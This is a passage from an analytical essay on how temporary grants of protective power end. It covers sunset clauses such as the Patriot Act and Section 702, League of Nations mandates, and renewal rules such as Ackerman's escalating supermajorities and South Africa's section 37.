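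In 1993 the international lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto", because it prevents the Council from ending a measure rather than from adopting one. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease or end the embargo on Iraq, but the United States and Britain did not. The embargo lasted until May 2003, after American and British forces had overthrown the Iraqi government.

In 2000 the Council began to put time limits on new sanctions. It imposed an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea for 12 months and a ban on buying rough diamonds from Sierra Leone for 18 months. The embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea expired in 2001, so no one had to gather nine votes to lift it.

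Time limits shift the veto from members who want to keep a measure to members who want to end it. The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea, for example, have no end date, but the mandate of the experts who monitored them needed renewal every year. In March 2024 thirteen of the fifteen members voted to renew it, and Russia vetoed the resolution. The experts' work ended a month later, while the sanctions stayed in force because Russia could not lift them alone. An end date is risky where one hostile party can block renewal. The risk is lower in the US Senate, where blocking renewal takes 41 members.

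### What a sunset assumes

There are reasons for sunsets besides vote counts. Gersen recommends temporary laws for newly recognized risks, where the first decision is likely to be wrong, and thinks permanent laws work better where it is likely to be right. A second decision lets legislators use what they have learned and gives their alarm time to subside. John Finn, whose 2010 article on antiterrorism sunsets is one of Lauenroth's sources, stresses that regular votes lead to regular public debate, in which the executive has to take part.

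Berman replies that counterterrorism sunsets have not lived up to these hopes, and that the reasoning depends on assumptions that often fail.

One assumption behind sunset clauses is that the sense of crisis will have faded by the end date. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman relied on it in September 2001 when he proposed that any new security law expire after two years, so that Congress could consider permanent legislation "after the initial panic has subsided". Attorney General John Ashcroft objected, "No one can guarantee that terrorism will sunset in two years." Ashcroft wanted to keep the powers, but his point also counts against relying on sunsets to remove them, because nobody can know whether the date will fall in a quiet year or a week after another attack.

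Legislators may also vote to renew a power without feeling any panic. If they let it lapse, the next attack may appear to prove that the country needed it, whereas hardly any event could embarrass them for renewing it. The executive can keep the sense of danger alive too. Gross and Ní Aoláin (2015), in *The Rhetoric of War*, argue that an atmosphere of crisis strengthens the executive's power to shape how people understand a conflict. Even so, the argument about panic keeps some force, because a vote four years after an attack will probably be calmer than one six weeks after it.

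Setting an end date also assumes that legislators will learn something before it arrives and use it. Lauenroth counted articles on the national security website Lawfare with "Section 702" in the title. He found five in 2018, after a debate the previous year had led to a renewal that January, and 27 in 2023, when the power was about to expire. He also credits the deadline with making the government declassify an unprecedented number of documents. The article count is weak evidence, because 2023 was also a year of revelations about the FBI's misuse of the power. Lauenroth admits that leaks, investigations and reports of abuse have usually started these debates. On his account, the deadline makes the debate more serious once it has started.

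Katyal's best example of learning is the law that created independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials outside the normal chain of command. Congress first passed it in 1978 for five years and renewed it several times. After the investigations of the Iran-Contra affair and of President Clinton, members of Congress no longer wanted it. Voting to repeal a law about ethics in government would have been awkward, but they could let it expire without a vote. The example applies only partly to protective powers, because independent counsels investigated the executive and so presidents had little reason to fight for them.

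The evidence on sunset reviews of state agencies is also mixed. Katyal cites a finding that states closed one in five of the agencies they reviewed, changed one in three, and re-created fewer than half with little or no change. But Gersen quotes the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought states had abolished only trivial regulations they would probably have repealed anyway.

In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) is more pessimistic about learning in general. She argues that lawmakers are unlikely to know in advance which provisions should expire or when, and that pressure from interest groups often keeps them from using what they learn. She wants a presumption against temporary laws. However, her main examples are tax breaks, and she weakens the presumption for emergencies and experiments, where she thinks these problems are less likely.

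### Whether Congress can match the president

Berman's other doubt concerns the president's outsized role in counterterrorism policy. The votes required give Congress a strong formal position at the end date, but it is useful only if Congress can tolerate letting the power lapse.

Lauenroth imagines that the 2001 authorization had been due to expire in 2014, when the Islamic State was advancing and the public supported air strikes. Letting the law lapse would also have ended the legal basis for the war in Afghanistan, and he says the choice might have been "politically disastrous" for Congress. He concludes that Congress would have had to renew the law and would have improved it in the process. That may be right if the president fears a lapse more than Congress does. If Congress fears it more, the president can demand renewal without changes, threaten to veto anything else, and blame Congress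 if the law expires. The end date forces a decision in both cases, but it gives Congress a bargaining advantage only when the president fears a lapse more.

The Section 702 renewal of April 2024 fits neither side's account neatly. Congress placed real limits on the executive. It required a supervisor or lawyer to approve FBI searches for Americans' communications, made audits of those searches mandatory, and ended nearly all FBI searches aimed at ordinary crime. But it did not require a warrant to search for Americans' communications, which civil liberties groups had wanted for years. This was the limit the executive fought hardest, and the government and its supporters argued that it would dangerously disrupt surveillance.

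### Easier to pass

The most serious charge against sunsets is Berman's claim that they help harsh laws to pass in the first place.

Kysar shows how an end date makes a tax cut easier to pass. Under congressional budget rules, a tax cut may need matching spending cuts or tax increases, and ending it after a few years lowers its official cost. Congressional staff listed 251 tax provisions due to expire between 2009 and 2020, while comparable lists from 1990 and 1991 had 18 and 15. Detention and surveillance powers cost the budget little, so this mechanism does not directly apply to them.

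Gersen's account of legislative effort does apply to protective powers. He separates the effort of enacting a law from the effort of maintaining it, which means defending it against repeal. He thinks a temporary law almost certainly takes less effort to enact, presumably because its opponents expect another chance to stop it. They have little reason to attack it before then, since few people will work to repeal a law in its second year if it ends in its third. The supporters face more work when the law comes up for renewal, because passing a bill is harder than blocking a repeal. Gersen concludes that the total effort may be higher or lower than for a permanent law. For a protector that wants a new power immediately after an attack, however, the lower initial effort may matter most.

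The Patriot Act offers some direct evidence that end dates win votes. Katyal cites a news report that Dick Armey, the Republican leader in the House, attributed much of the House's support for the bill to the principle of an end date. Senator Paul Wellstone was troubled by the bill, but the sunset reassured him. But the Act passed by 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate, so nearly 150 representatives would have had to switch sides to defeat it. The end date may have affected the bill's contents more than its passage, since without one, members might have insisted on removing some of the surveillance powers.

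Lauenroth replies that Berman mistakes correlation for cause. In his view, catastrophes make Congress overreact, and it sometimes adds an end date because it suspects it is overreacting. His examples are the authorizations of force of 2001 and 2002, which gave presidents too much power and had no end date. These show that Congress can overreach without a sunset clause. But Berman's argument requires only that an end date sometimes wins votes that a permanent bill would have lost, and Armey's estimate suggests that it does. The remaining disagreement is about how often this happens and how likely the power is to end when it comes up for renewal.

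### How long a renewable power lasts

A worked example shows how these two factors combine. The numbers are invented.

If a power comes up for renewal every four years and has a 5 percent chance of ending at each vote, it lasts 20 terms, or 80 years, on average. In general, the expected life is the length of the term divided by the chance of non-renewal. Most such powers would end before 80 years, but a few would last for centuries and raise the average. The chance of a power lasting 56 years, which takes 13 renewals, is slightly better than even.

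Suppose that the bill has a 40 percent chance of passing without an end date and an 80 percent chance with one. If passed, the permanent version would last 100 years on average before repeal, and the temporary version would last 80. Before the vote, the expected duration of the power is 0.4 × 100 = 40 years under the permanent bill and 0.8 × 80 = 64 years under the temporary one. Legislators who added the end date to limit the power would have increased its expected duration by more than half.

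The result depends heavily on the chance of renewal. The table holds the term at four years and the chance of enactment at 80 percent, and compares the results with the permanent bill's 40 years.

| Chance of renewal at each vote | Expected life once enacted | Expected years, counting the chance of enactment |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 200 years | 160 |
| 95% | 80 years | 64 |
| 92% | 50 years | 40 |
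| 90% | 40 years | 32 |
| 80% | 20 years | 16 |

With these numbers, the sunset reduces the expected years of power only if the chance of renewal is below 92 percent. At 95 percent renewal, the sunset increases the expected years if it raises the chance of passage from 40 percent to more than 50. If states really closed one in five agencies at review, the bottom row would describe them. Security powers probably belong higher in the table. Former congressman Daniel Lungren recounts that three different Congresses extended three temporary provisions of the Patriot Act. But three renewals are far too few to distinguish a renewal rate of 95 percent from one of 80 percent, because a power with an 80 percent chance at each vote would survive three votes about half the time.

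The same reasoning explains why a protector might willingly accept an end date. Gersen values a law as a stream of yearly benefits, each worth less than the one before because people discount the future. If a law is worth *v* each year and the discount factor is δ, a law that never ends is worth *v*/(1 − δ), which is 20*v* when δ is 0.95. A single four-year term is worth about 3.7*v*. But with a 95 percent chance of renewal every four years, the temporary law is worth about 16.4*v*, or 82 percent of the permanent law's value. An agency that accepted the end date would give up less than a fifth of the law's value and double its chance of getting the law.

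The example assumes that the chance of renewal stays the same, although it may rise as renewal becomes routine or fall sharply after a scandal. It counts every year of power equally, so it ignores the benefit of a renewal that narrows the power. It also assumes that Congress passes nothing if the permanent bill fails, when Congress might pass a milder bill. Finally, it treats more years of power as worse, which is true only if the power is unnecessary. The calculation is most useful to a legislator who opposes a bill and is deciding whether to accept an end date in exchange for a vote. If the bill will pass anyway, the end date has almost no downside. If it would fail without one, the legislator should carefully consider the likely chance of renewal.

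### Short and long terms

Past terms have varied widely. Human Rights First's *Myth v. Fact* counts ten earlier authorizations of force with end dates, including 18 months for Lebanon in 1983 and about five months for Somalia in 1993. The independent counsel law ran for five years at a time because, a Senate committee explained, Congress needed time to see how it worked before reviewing it. For the Patriot Act, Ackerman suggested two years, Ashcroft wanted no limit or perhaps five years, and Congress chose about four years for the parts it made temporary.

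Gersen expects everyone affected by a law to treat it as permanent when its end date is far away. Opponents must then work for repeal and face a presidential veto, so a sunset does very little for most of a ten-year term. Shorter terms keep the end date in view, but Congress and the agencies have to prepare for renewal more often. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania published a complaint that Section 702's opponents bring back rejected proposals at every renewal. Its author thinks such frequent review may have made sense when the power was new but no longer does. That is a reasonable argument for longer terms once a power has a record, although opponents whose proposals narrowly failed can reasonably ask for another vote. Frequent deadlines can also disrupt a department's work. Carrie Cordero, a security lawyer quoted by Gilmer (2023) in *Homeland Security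 Tools at Risk as Congress Ducks To-Do List*, said that sunsets usefully force Congress to conduct oversight but can endanger a department's ability to do its job.

Shorter terms do not always make a power end sooner. If the chance of renewal stayed at 95 percent per vote, moving from four-year to one-year terms would cut the power's expected life from 80 years to 20. But if legislators began to treat the yearly vote as a formality and renewed 98.75 percent of the time, the expected life would be 80 years again. A drafter who shortens the term should therefore ask whether legislators will have time to examine the power before each vote. An annual vote on a secret program that nobody has had time to review may restrain the program less than a careful vote every four years.

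Lauenroth leaves open whether the end date should fall in an election year, when public pressure is greatest, or as far from an election as possible, when members may deliberate more calmly. An election-year date suits a power whose dangers voters can see, such as the power to wage war or impose a curfew. For a technical surveillance power that few voters understand, the year after an election is probably better, because members have more time and less reason to fear attack advertisements. Either way, the date should not fall in the last days of a session. Section 702 was due to expire on December 31, 2023, but Congress postponed the decision to April 2024 and then renewed the power a few hours after it had expired.

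## Ending the mandate on a condition instead of a date

An end date takes effect whether or not the danger has passed. Drafters who worry about this sometimes tie the end of a power to a condition instead, so that the protector leaves once the people it protects can look after themselves. The victors of the First World War tried this on a large scale when they had to decide what to do with Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire.

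Several of the Allied powers that had seized German and Ottoman territories in the First World War wanted to annex them. They accepted instead Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the League's founding treaty. It put each territory under a "mandate", which authorised one state, the "mandatory", to govern on the League's behalf. Under Article 22, the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" formed a "sacred trust of civilisation".

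### Three classes of mandate

*The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, an annotated text from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, notes that the drafters wrote Article 22 without knowing exactly which territories each class of mandate would cover.

| Class | Territories | The mandatory's authority | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq, Syria and Lebanon, Palestine, Trans-Jordan | "administrative advice and assistance" to provisionally recognized nations | when they "are able to stand alone" |
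| B | Tanganyika, Ruanda-Urundi, and the two parts each of Togoland and the Cameroons | full administration, with bans on abuses such as the slave trade and on military bases | not stated |
| C | South West Africa, New Guinea, Western Samoa, Nauru, Japan's North Pacific islands | administration as an "integral" part of the mandatory's own territory, with similar safeguards | not stated |

The article stated how a mandate would end only for the A class. For the others, the words "not yet" in its first paragraph implied that the arrangement was temporary, but nothing described how it would end. South Africa, which held South West Africa (today's Namibia) under a C mandate, later relied on this gap, citing commentators who thought C mandates "not far removed from annexation".

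The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), an advisory opinion for the UN Security Council. It held that all three classes of mandate had the same ultimate objective of self-determination and independence. The Court treated the meaning of phrases such as "sacred trust" as evolving, and read them in the light of half a century of later law, including the General Assembly's 1960 declaration on independence for colonial peoples. Readers of a mandate can thus find an implied limit in it as well as an implied power. But the people of South West Africa waited fifty years for this reading, so a drafter who wants a grant of power to end should state when it ends.

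### Who judged whether a people was ready

Article 22 did not assign anyone to decide when a people could stand alone, but it required each mandatory to send an annual report on its territory to the Council, the League's executive body. The Permanent Mandates Commission examined the reports and advised the Council. The mandatories thus wrote the main evidence about their own conduct. They had also submitted the terms of their own mandates, which the Council reviewed and sometimes revised before approval.

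From 1923 the inhabitants could petition the League, but only through the government they were complaining about. The United States, which never joined the League, negotiated treaties that gave it copies of the reports on several territories, but this did not add a second source of information.

In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice asked who guards the guardians, and answered that the mandatory was accountable to international bodies. That accountability works only while the mandatory keeps reporting to them.

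### Iraq in 1932

Iraq was the only mandated territory to become an independent state under the League, according to the Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*, the outline of a talk by the historian Susan Pedersen.

The Allies chose Britain as the mandatory power for Iraq in April 1920. A government under King Feisal soon took office, and Britain dealt with it mainly by treaty. A treaty of January 1926 required a review every four years of whether Iraq should be put forward for League membership. In November 1929 Britain announced that it would recommend Iraq for admission in 1932. It then sent the Permanent Mandates Commission a special report on Iraq's progress from 1920 to 1931 to show that the country met the conditions for ending a mandate. The League Council adopted its terms for ending the mandate in May 1932, and Iraq ratified them in July. On October 3 the Assembly, in which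 every member state had a vote, admitted Iraq unanimously, and the mandate ended that day.

Tying the end of Iraq's mandate to League admission was a better procedure than anything in Article 22. Under the Covenant, the Assembly could admit only a "fully self-governing" state, and only by a two-thirds vote, so admission served as outside confirmation that the state could govern itself. The four-yearly review and the announced year also gave the decision a schedule. Although the formal test was a condition, the mandate ended roughly on a date that Britain had named three years earlier.

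However, Britain wanted to leave, so the end of the mandate does not mean that Iraq was ready. In Pedersen's account, an agreement with nationalist elites let Britain keep crucial economic concessions and military rights while escaping the League's irritating scrutiny. A new treaty of alliance took effect on the day the mandate ended and was to run for 25 years, about twice as long as the mandate had lasted. Like Lysander in Hamilton's story, Britain no longer held the title but kept much of the power. Meanwhile, the League's experts, who had to read the evidence, grew more sceptical that independent statehood was a cure-all.

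The League of Nations' *Resolution on Mandates* (1946), adopted at the Assembly's last session, welcomed Iraq's progress to "complete independence". Iraq did gain from the end of the mandate, since it then dealt with Britain as a fellow member of the League, and Britain's treaty rights, unlike its mandate, had an end date. But Britain kept military rights on Iraqi soil, which made Iraq an odd example of a state standing alone. A protector can misjudge readiness in its own favour by declaring a state ready too early as well as too late.

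France was slower in Syria and Lebanon. Its 1922 mandate called for a basic law, which France issued only in 1930. In 1936 it signed treaties with both countries that would take effect when they joined the League, but then delayed ratifying them. In 1939 it transferred the district of Alexandretta to Turkey. The mandate ended because of the war. In June 1941, as Free French forces took the territories from the Vichy government with British help, their commander proclaimed both countries free and independent. France had accepted in principle that they could govern themselves, but it kept control for years because ending the mandate required its signature.

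### South West Africa

South Africa did not want to leave South West Africa. In April 1946, as the League was closing, South Africa's representative announced a plan to make the territory an integral part of the Union of South Africa, and promised to keep observing the mandate in the meantime. Later that year South Africa asked the new UN General Assembly to approve the incorporation. The Assembly refused and recommended placing the territory under the UN's own system of supervision. South Africa dropped the plan but did not accept the supervision. On July 11, 1949, it wrote that "in the interests of efficient administration" it would send no more reports.

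South Africa argued that its duty to report had ended with the League of Nations, because the body that received the reports no longer existed, and that the mandate and its other obligations had therefore ended too. The International Court of Justice rejected this in 1971, as it had in earlier cases. It held that an institution created to fulfil a sacred trust "cannot be presumed to lapse before the achievement of its purpose". Article 80 of the UN Charter had preserved the rights of peoples under existing mandates until new agreements replaced them, and the General Assembly had taken over the League's supervision. South Africa had also rejected a UN offer of a system no stricter than the League's.

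The ruling on the League's end protected the inhabitants, because without it the territory would have reverted to something like a colony. But a protector could use the same principle to keep its power for as long as its purpose remained unfinished.

Ethiopia and Liberia had sued South Africa, but in July 1966 the International Court ruled, in a split vote, that it could not decide the dispute, according to South African History Online's *This Day in History*. On October 27 the General Assembly voted to end the mandate, with 114 votes for, 2 against (South Africa and Portugal) and 3 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Question of South West Africa* (1966). The resolution declared that South Africa had failed in its obligations and had "in fact, disavowed the Mandate", and it placed the territory under direct UN responsibility.

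The mandate ended because of South Africa's misconduct, not because the territory's people were ready for independence. The UN General Assembly declared that they had an inalienable right to independence, whatever their stage of development. South Africa objected that the Covenant had never given the League power to dismiss a mandatory for misconduct, and that any such power would need the mandatory's cooperation. The judges answered that, under general treaty law, parties may end a treaty over a serious breach even if the text does not mention it, and without the consent of the party that broke it.

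The judges found, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa's presence was illegal and that it must withdraw immediately. They also found, by 11 to 4, that UN members must not recognize or support its rule there. They made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, so that the inhabitants would not suffer for the illegality. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, one of the two dissenters, thought the Assembly had not validly revoked the mandate and that South Africa remained bound by its duties. His view would have left the inhabitants with no way to enforce the trust against an unwilling trustee, though he was right that the Covenant had no clause on dismissal.

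South Africa stayed in Namibia after the General Assembly voted to end its mandate. The Assembly lacked the power to make it withdraw and had turned to the Security Council. According to International Court of Justice records, the Council called for withdrawal in 1969 and declared the occupation illegal in January 1970. Namibia became independent in 1990, 24 years after the Assembly's vote.

### UN trusteeship

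The UN replaced mandates with trusteeship, which required a new agreement for each territory. The International Court judged its supervision wider and more effective than the League's. By 1971, every mandated territory except South West Africa had either become independent or come under trusteeship, and only two were still trust territories. One was the group of Pacific islands that the United States had taken from Japan. The last part of that territory, Palau, became independent in 1994, though the United States remained responsible for its defence. Palau had spent nearly 74 years under a mandate or trusteeship, longer than South West Africa had.

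Trusteeship's good record does not prove that the condition worked, because ordinary colonies with no such promise were becoming independent in the same years. Tanganyika, a trust territory, gained independence in 1961, and Kenya, the British colony next to it, followed in 1963. Supervision may have brought Tanganyika's independence forward by a year or two, but the general retreat from empire was probably the main cause. The Court partly acknowledged this when it called the end of tutelage a manifestation of the development that had produced so many new states.

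### Writing a condition that can be met

"Able to stand alone" has no agreed measure. Few states could defend themselves without allies, and readers can interpret the phrase as strictly or loosely as they like. A drafter can replace it with conditions that an outsider could check, for example that local revenue has covered ordinary spending for three years, that local judges sit in the courts, and that an elected government has handed over office peacefully. A territory could meet all three conditions and still be unable to hold off a neighbour, but the protector would at least have to name any condition that was unmet.

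Someone other than the protector has to certify that the condition has been met. The certifier needs independent evidence, from inspectors or from petitions sent directly to the certifier. Holding a popular vote is attractive but does not remove the problem, because much depends on who conducts it. In 1946 South Africa said it would find out the population's views before asking for incorporation, and in the 1971 case it proposed a plebiscite supervised jointly by the Court and its own government.

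Even an honest certifier cannot help if the protector keeps its ward unready. A mandatory power ran the schools, the civil service and the police, so it largely decided whether the inhabitants would get the experience that the condition required. South Africa's official policy in South West Africa was complete separation of the races, which the International Court of Justice called a flagrant violation of the purposes and principles of the UN Charter. A population shut out of government cannot easily show that it can govern, so if readiness is the only condition for ending the mandate, the protector's failure to prepare the population lengthens its term.

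The remedy is to treat slow progress as a reason to replace the protector instead of extending its power. This requires deciding who provides protection separately from whether the territory needs it. The Nauru mandate did this in a small way. The League gave it to the British Empire, and an agreement among Britain, Australia and New Zealand assigned the administration to Australia for five years at a time. Nauru also shows why a protector might want to stay. In 1919 the Allies told Germany that mandatories would "derive no benefit from such trusteeship", but that July the same three governments agreed to take over the company that mined the island's phosphate.

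A backstop date limits how long a biased certifier can prolong a mandate. Suppose a people is ready for the mandate to end, and each year the certifier admits this with probability *q*. The average wait is 1/*q* years, which is 2 years for a fair certifier with *q* at 50 percent and 50 years for a reluctant one with *q* at 2 percent. If the mandate ends in any case 20 years after readiness, the average wait becomes (1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰)/*q*. The fair certifier's average barely changes, but the reluctant one's falls to about 17 years. These figures are invented, and they leave out the main difficulty, which is that nobody setting the date in advance knows when the people will be ready. A backstop set too early would end the protection of people who still need it.

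The backstop can therefore end the mandate unless an outside body votes that the condition is still unmet. This changes the default as a sunset clause does. Drafters should also name a successor to that body and write an explicit power to dismiss the protector for breach, since judges had to supply both for South West Africa.

### When a date is better

Conditions make the most sense when nobody can predict how long the danger will last. In 1919 no one could have chosen a single year that suited the end of the mandates over Iraq, Samoa and Ruanda. A condition also gives the protector a goal, whereas a protector with only a date can do nothing for ten years and then leave. For similar reasons, some proposed agreements to restrict AI development set conditions for lifting the restrictions.

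A uniform 25-year term from December 1920 would also have caused trouble. The C mandates would have expired in December 1945, when the Permanent Mandates Commission had not met for about six years and the UN had barely begun. Samoa and New Guinea would have lost their legal government with no working body to renew or replace it.

But the same date would have helped South West Africa. South Africa would have had to ask for a renewal, and the Assembly, which refused incorporation in 1946, could have demanded continued reports in return. If South Africa had refused, its legal title would have ended some twenty years sooner. Its troops and officials might well have stayed, as they did after 1966. Other states would have had more time to press a government with no legal claim, though it is hard to say whether they would have used that time.

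If a mandate ends on a condition, someone must decide whether that condition has been met, which raises Hamilton's question of who shall judge the continuance of the danger. A fixed date avoids this problem, and is safer where the protector profits from its position and the people could manage under ordinary law. Where a sudden end would leave them without government or defence, it makes sense to end the protection itself on a condition and give whoever provides it a fixed term.

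## Deciding who renews and by what majority

A fixed term does little to limit a protector that can renew its own power, or one whose requests for renewal are always approved. According to Temple University, constitutions regulate how an emergency begins much more closely than how it ends. Those that do regulate the ending differ mainly in who may extend emergency powers and how many votes that takes.

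### A term nobody could extend

In a crisis the Senate of the Roman Republic could propose that the two consuls, the chief executives for the year, appoint a dictator. He held vast military and police powers for at most six months, and no one could renew the term. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, counts about ninety dictators over three centuries. None overstayed his term, and none used his powers to name another dictator when it ended.

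Ackerman partly credits a second rule, which barred the consul who appointed a dictator from choosing himself. Consuls therefore had strong reason to resist a dictatorship unless Rome needed one. A dictator also depended on the Senate for money and had no authority to start an offensive war.

The Romans appointed no dictators after 202 BC until Sulla, whose army had just won a civil war, revived the office in 82 BC. The law appointing him did not include the old six-month limit or any other end date, though he resigned within a few years. Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, received it for ten years in 46, and received it for life early in 44, shortly before his murder. Both men commanded armies loyal to them personally. The six-month limit had worked among aristocrats who took turns in office and restrained one another, but it was unenforceable against someone they could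 no longer stop.

Ackerman thinks a modern state could not copy the Roman office, because it would be odd to replace an experienced prime minister with a temporary dictator at the worst moment. Poland bans repeated renewal, as Rome did, but keeps the same leader in office. Its president may declare an emergency for up to ninety days, and the Sejm, the stronger chamber of parliament, may extend it once, for up to sixty more. Ackerman objects that the emergency must then end even if the crisis continues, which invites the government to break the law.

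In September 2021 Poland's government declared an emergency along the border with Belarus, which was steering migrants across, and later used the one extension it was allowed. As the emergency ended, parliament passed an ordinary law that let the interior minister continue closing the border area. This conversion got around the limit legally, and the ban on a second extension probably made it more attractive.

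### The president renews his own powers

By the early 1970s the United States had four national emergencies that presidents had declared and never ended, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. A Senate committee counted about 470 statutory provisions that gave the executive extra powers in such emergencies. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which cancelled the powers that rested on the old emergencies. Under the Act, each new emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding ninety days that it will continue.

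Because the president decides whether to renew a national emergency, the end date has had little effect. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, after militants had seized the American embassy, and by November 2025 he and his successors had continued it 46 times. Roughly fifty emergencies were then in force. Most support sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals. Congress broadly favors these sanctions, so the age of the emergencies alone does not show abuse.

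As an outside check, the Act requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. Neither chamber held such a vote for more than four decades. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, with a resolution signed by President Biden, who had already planned to end it a month later.

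The duty to vote on ending an emergency is also weak because the House can avoid the vote by changing how it counts days. A resolution to end an emergency normally reaches the floor within a set number of calendar days. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against the emergencies behind the first new tariffs.

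Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, introduced in 2019, would have moved the decision to Congress. An emergency would have ended after thirty days unless both chambers approved it, and they would have had to approve it again each year. The bill did not pass.

France's constitution requires even less of its president than the American Act does. Article 16 lets the president take the measures a grave crisis requires, with no obligation to renew them. Charles de Gaulle, the only president to use it, invoked it in 1961 against a military revolt in Algeria and kept the powers for months after the revolt had failed. Since 2008 the Constitutional Council has had to state publicly, after sixty days, whether the conditions still hold, but the president still decides when to give up the powers.

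### A legislature that always agrees

On the last weekend of March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people. President Nayib Bukele asked the Legislative Assembly for a state of exception, and it approved one that Sunday. The decree suspended arrested people's rights to a lawyer and to be told the reason for their arrest. It also raised the limit on how long police could hold them before bringing them to a judge from three days to fifteen.

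El Salvador's constitution limits each suspension of rights to thirty days and requires the votes of three quarters of all deputies to allow longer detention. But 67 of the 84 deputies voted for the decree, four more than necessary, and after the 2024 election Bukele's party and its allies held 57 of 60 seats. By the start of 2026 the Assembly had extended the measure about 45 times, and the police had arrested about 90,000 people, roughly one resident in seventy.

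Judges did not provide a second check on the Assembly, which in May 2021 had dismissed all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber and appointed replacements the same night.

Bukele's supporters point out that the official murder rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to about 2 in 2024, and that he won re-election that year with about 85 percent of the vote. A legislature that keeps extending such a popular measure may be doing what its voters want. The harm falls mostly on the people in prison and their families, who are too few to change an election. Bukele himself has said that the government released about 8,000 people as innocent. Monthly votes could not protect them because almost no legislator had a reason to vote against renewal.

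### A council where one member can refuse

In March 1978, after Israel invaded southern Lebanon, the UN Security Council sent the United Nations Interim Force in Lebanon to confirm Israel's withdrawal, help restore peace, and help the Lebanese government regain its authority in the area. The first mandate ran for six months. Israel completed its withdrawal in 2000, but the Council kept renewing the mandate and enlarged the force after the 2006 war.

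Any of the five permanent members could have ended the "interim" force by vetoing its renewal, but none did in 47 years. A government that vetoes a peacekeeping mission gets blamed if fighting follows, while renewing the mission has little downside. The force's third task also had no clear end point, like the mandates that were to end when a people could stand alone.

In 2025 the United States wanted to end UNIFIL, the UN force in Lebanon. Because it could veto any renewal, France and others who wanted to keep the force negotiated over how long it would stay. On August 28 the Security Council unanimously extended the mandate "a final time", to December 31, 2026, with a year after that for the troops to withdraw.

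One government could end the peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon by refusing to renew it, for reasons unrelated to whether peacekeepers were still needed there. The risk of a veto did not make the Council examine the mission more closely each year. Letting one member block renewal may suit a power so dangerous that it should continue only with everyone's consent, but not a body like the North Korea monitors, whose work one member wanted to stop.

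### Majorities that rise with time

Ackerman's own design, the "supermajoritarian escalator", makes renewal steadily harder. He wrote it for the aftermath of a terrorist attack, when the government detains people without the evidence that criminal law requires. The executive could act alone for one week, or for two at most if the legislature is not sitting. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

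He gives several reasons for requiring larger majorities for later renewals. Detaining someone for six months disrupts their life far more than detaining them for a week, so the justification should grow with time. Repeated votes by a bare majority could make the emergency feel normal. A governing party can also use an emergency to win elections, which is harder when it needs opposition votes to extend the emergency. He expects a president to use the powers more gently from the start, knowing that later votes will be hard to win.

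Raising the required majority at each renewal also helps legislators who want to end the emergency but fear looking weak. They can vote for it once or twice, while a simple majority would carry it anyway, and later say that they have supported the president but the emergency has gone on long enough.

Suppose that 62 percent of legislators support an emergency and never change their minds.

| Stage | Support needed | Stage ends, at the latest | Result with 62 percent |
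|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | none | week 2 | continues |
| First extension | over 50% | month 3½ | passes |
| Second extension | 60% | month 5½ | passes |
| Third extension | 70% | month 7½ | fails |
| Later extensions | 80% | every two months | not reached |

The emergency ends after about five and a half months, or a little over four if the executive has only one week and the first extension lasts two months. Under a simple-majority rule, the same 62 percent could continue it indefinitely.

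Support usually changes, so a second invented case is more realistic. Support starts at 95 percent and falls by three points a month. If the votes are held on the latest dates in the table, the emergency passes the 60 percent vote with about 84 percent support and the 70 percent vote with about 78 percent, then fails the 80 percent vote after seven and a half months. Under a simple-majority rule, it would have lasted about fifteen months. If support stays at 85 percent, however, the emergency never ends under either rule. El Salvador's government, with 57 of 60 seats, would have won all of Ackerman's votes.

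The rule might have mattered in Turkey. After the failed coup of July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government declared an emergency for three months, and parliament kept extending it by simple majority until July 2018. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *State of Emergency*, recount that Erdoğan used it to detain thousands of people without trial, dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and change the constitution in the presidency's favor. His party held 317 of the 550 seats and the nationalist party that backed him held 40, for a total of 65 percent. Under Ackerman's steps, if Erdoğan had obeyed the vote, the emergency would have ended by early January 2017, three months before the referendum that approved the constitutional changes.

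### South Africa's two steps

South Africa had enacted a simpler version in its 1996 constitution, after long states of emergency under apartheid. Under section 37, a declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months. The first needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60 percent. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote, and courts may rule on whether a declaration or an extension is valid.

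The threshold never rises above 60 percent, so a government with a steady 62 percent could renew forever, a weakness Ackerman pointed out although he admired the provision. An extension needs 240 of the 400 seats. The African National Congress won 266 in 1999 and kept more than 240 until 2019, when it won 230. In 2024 it won 159. The clause therefore barely limited the government for its first two decades but is now a serious limit. Drafters who set a fixed threshold are guessing how large the biggest party will be.

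The section specifies whether the percentage is of all members or only of those voting, a detail Ackerman left open. In January 2018, the House voted to renew Section 702 by a majority of 61 percent of those voting, which was 59 percent of all members. A 60 percent rule would have renewed the power if it counted only those voting, but ended it if it counted all members. When all members are counted, as in South Africa, an absence has the same effect as a vote against renewal.

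### Objections to the escalator

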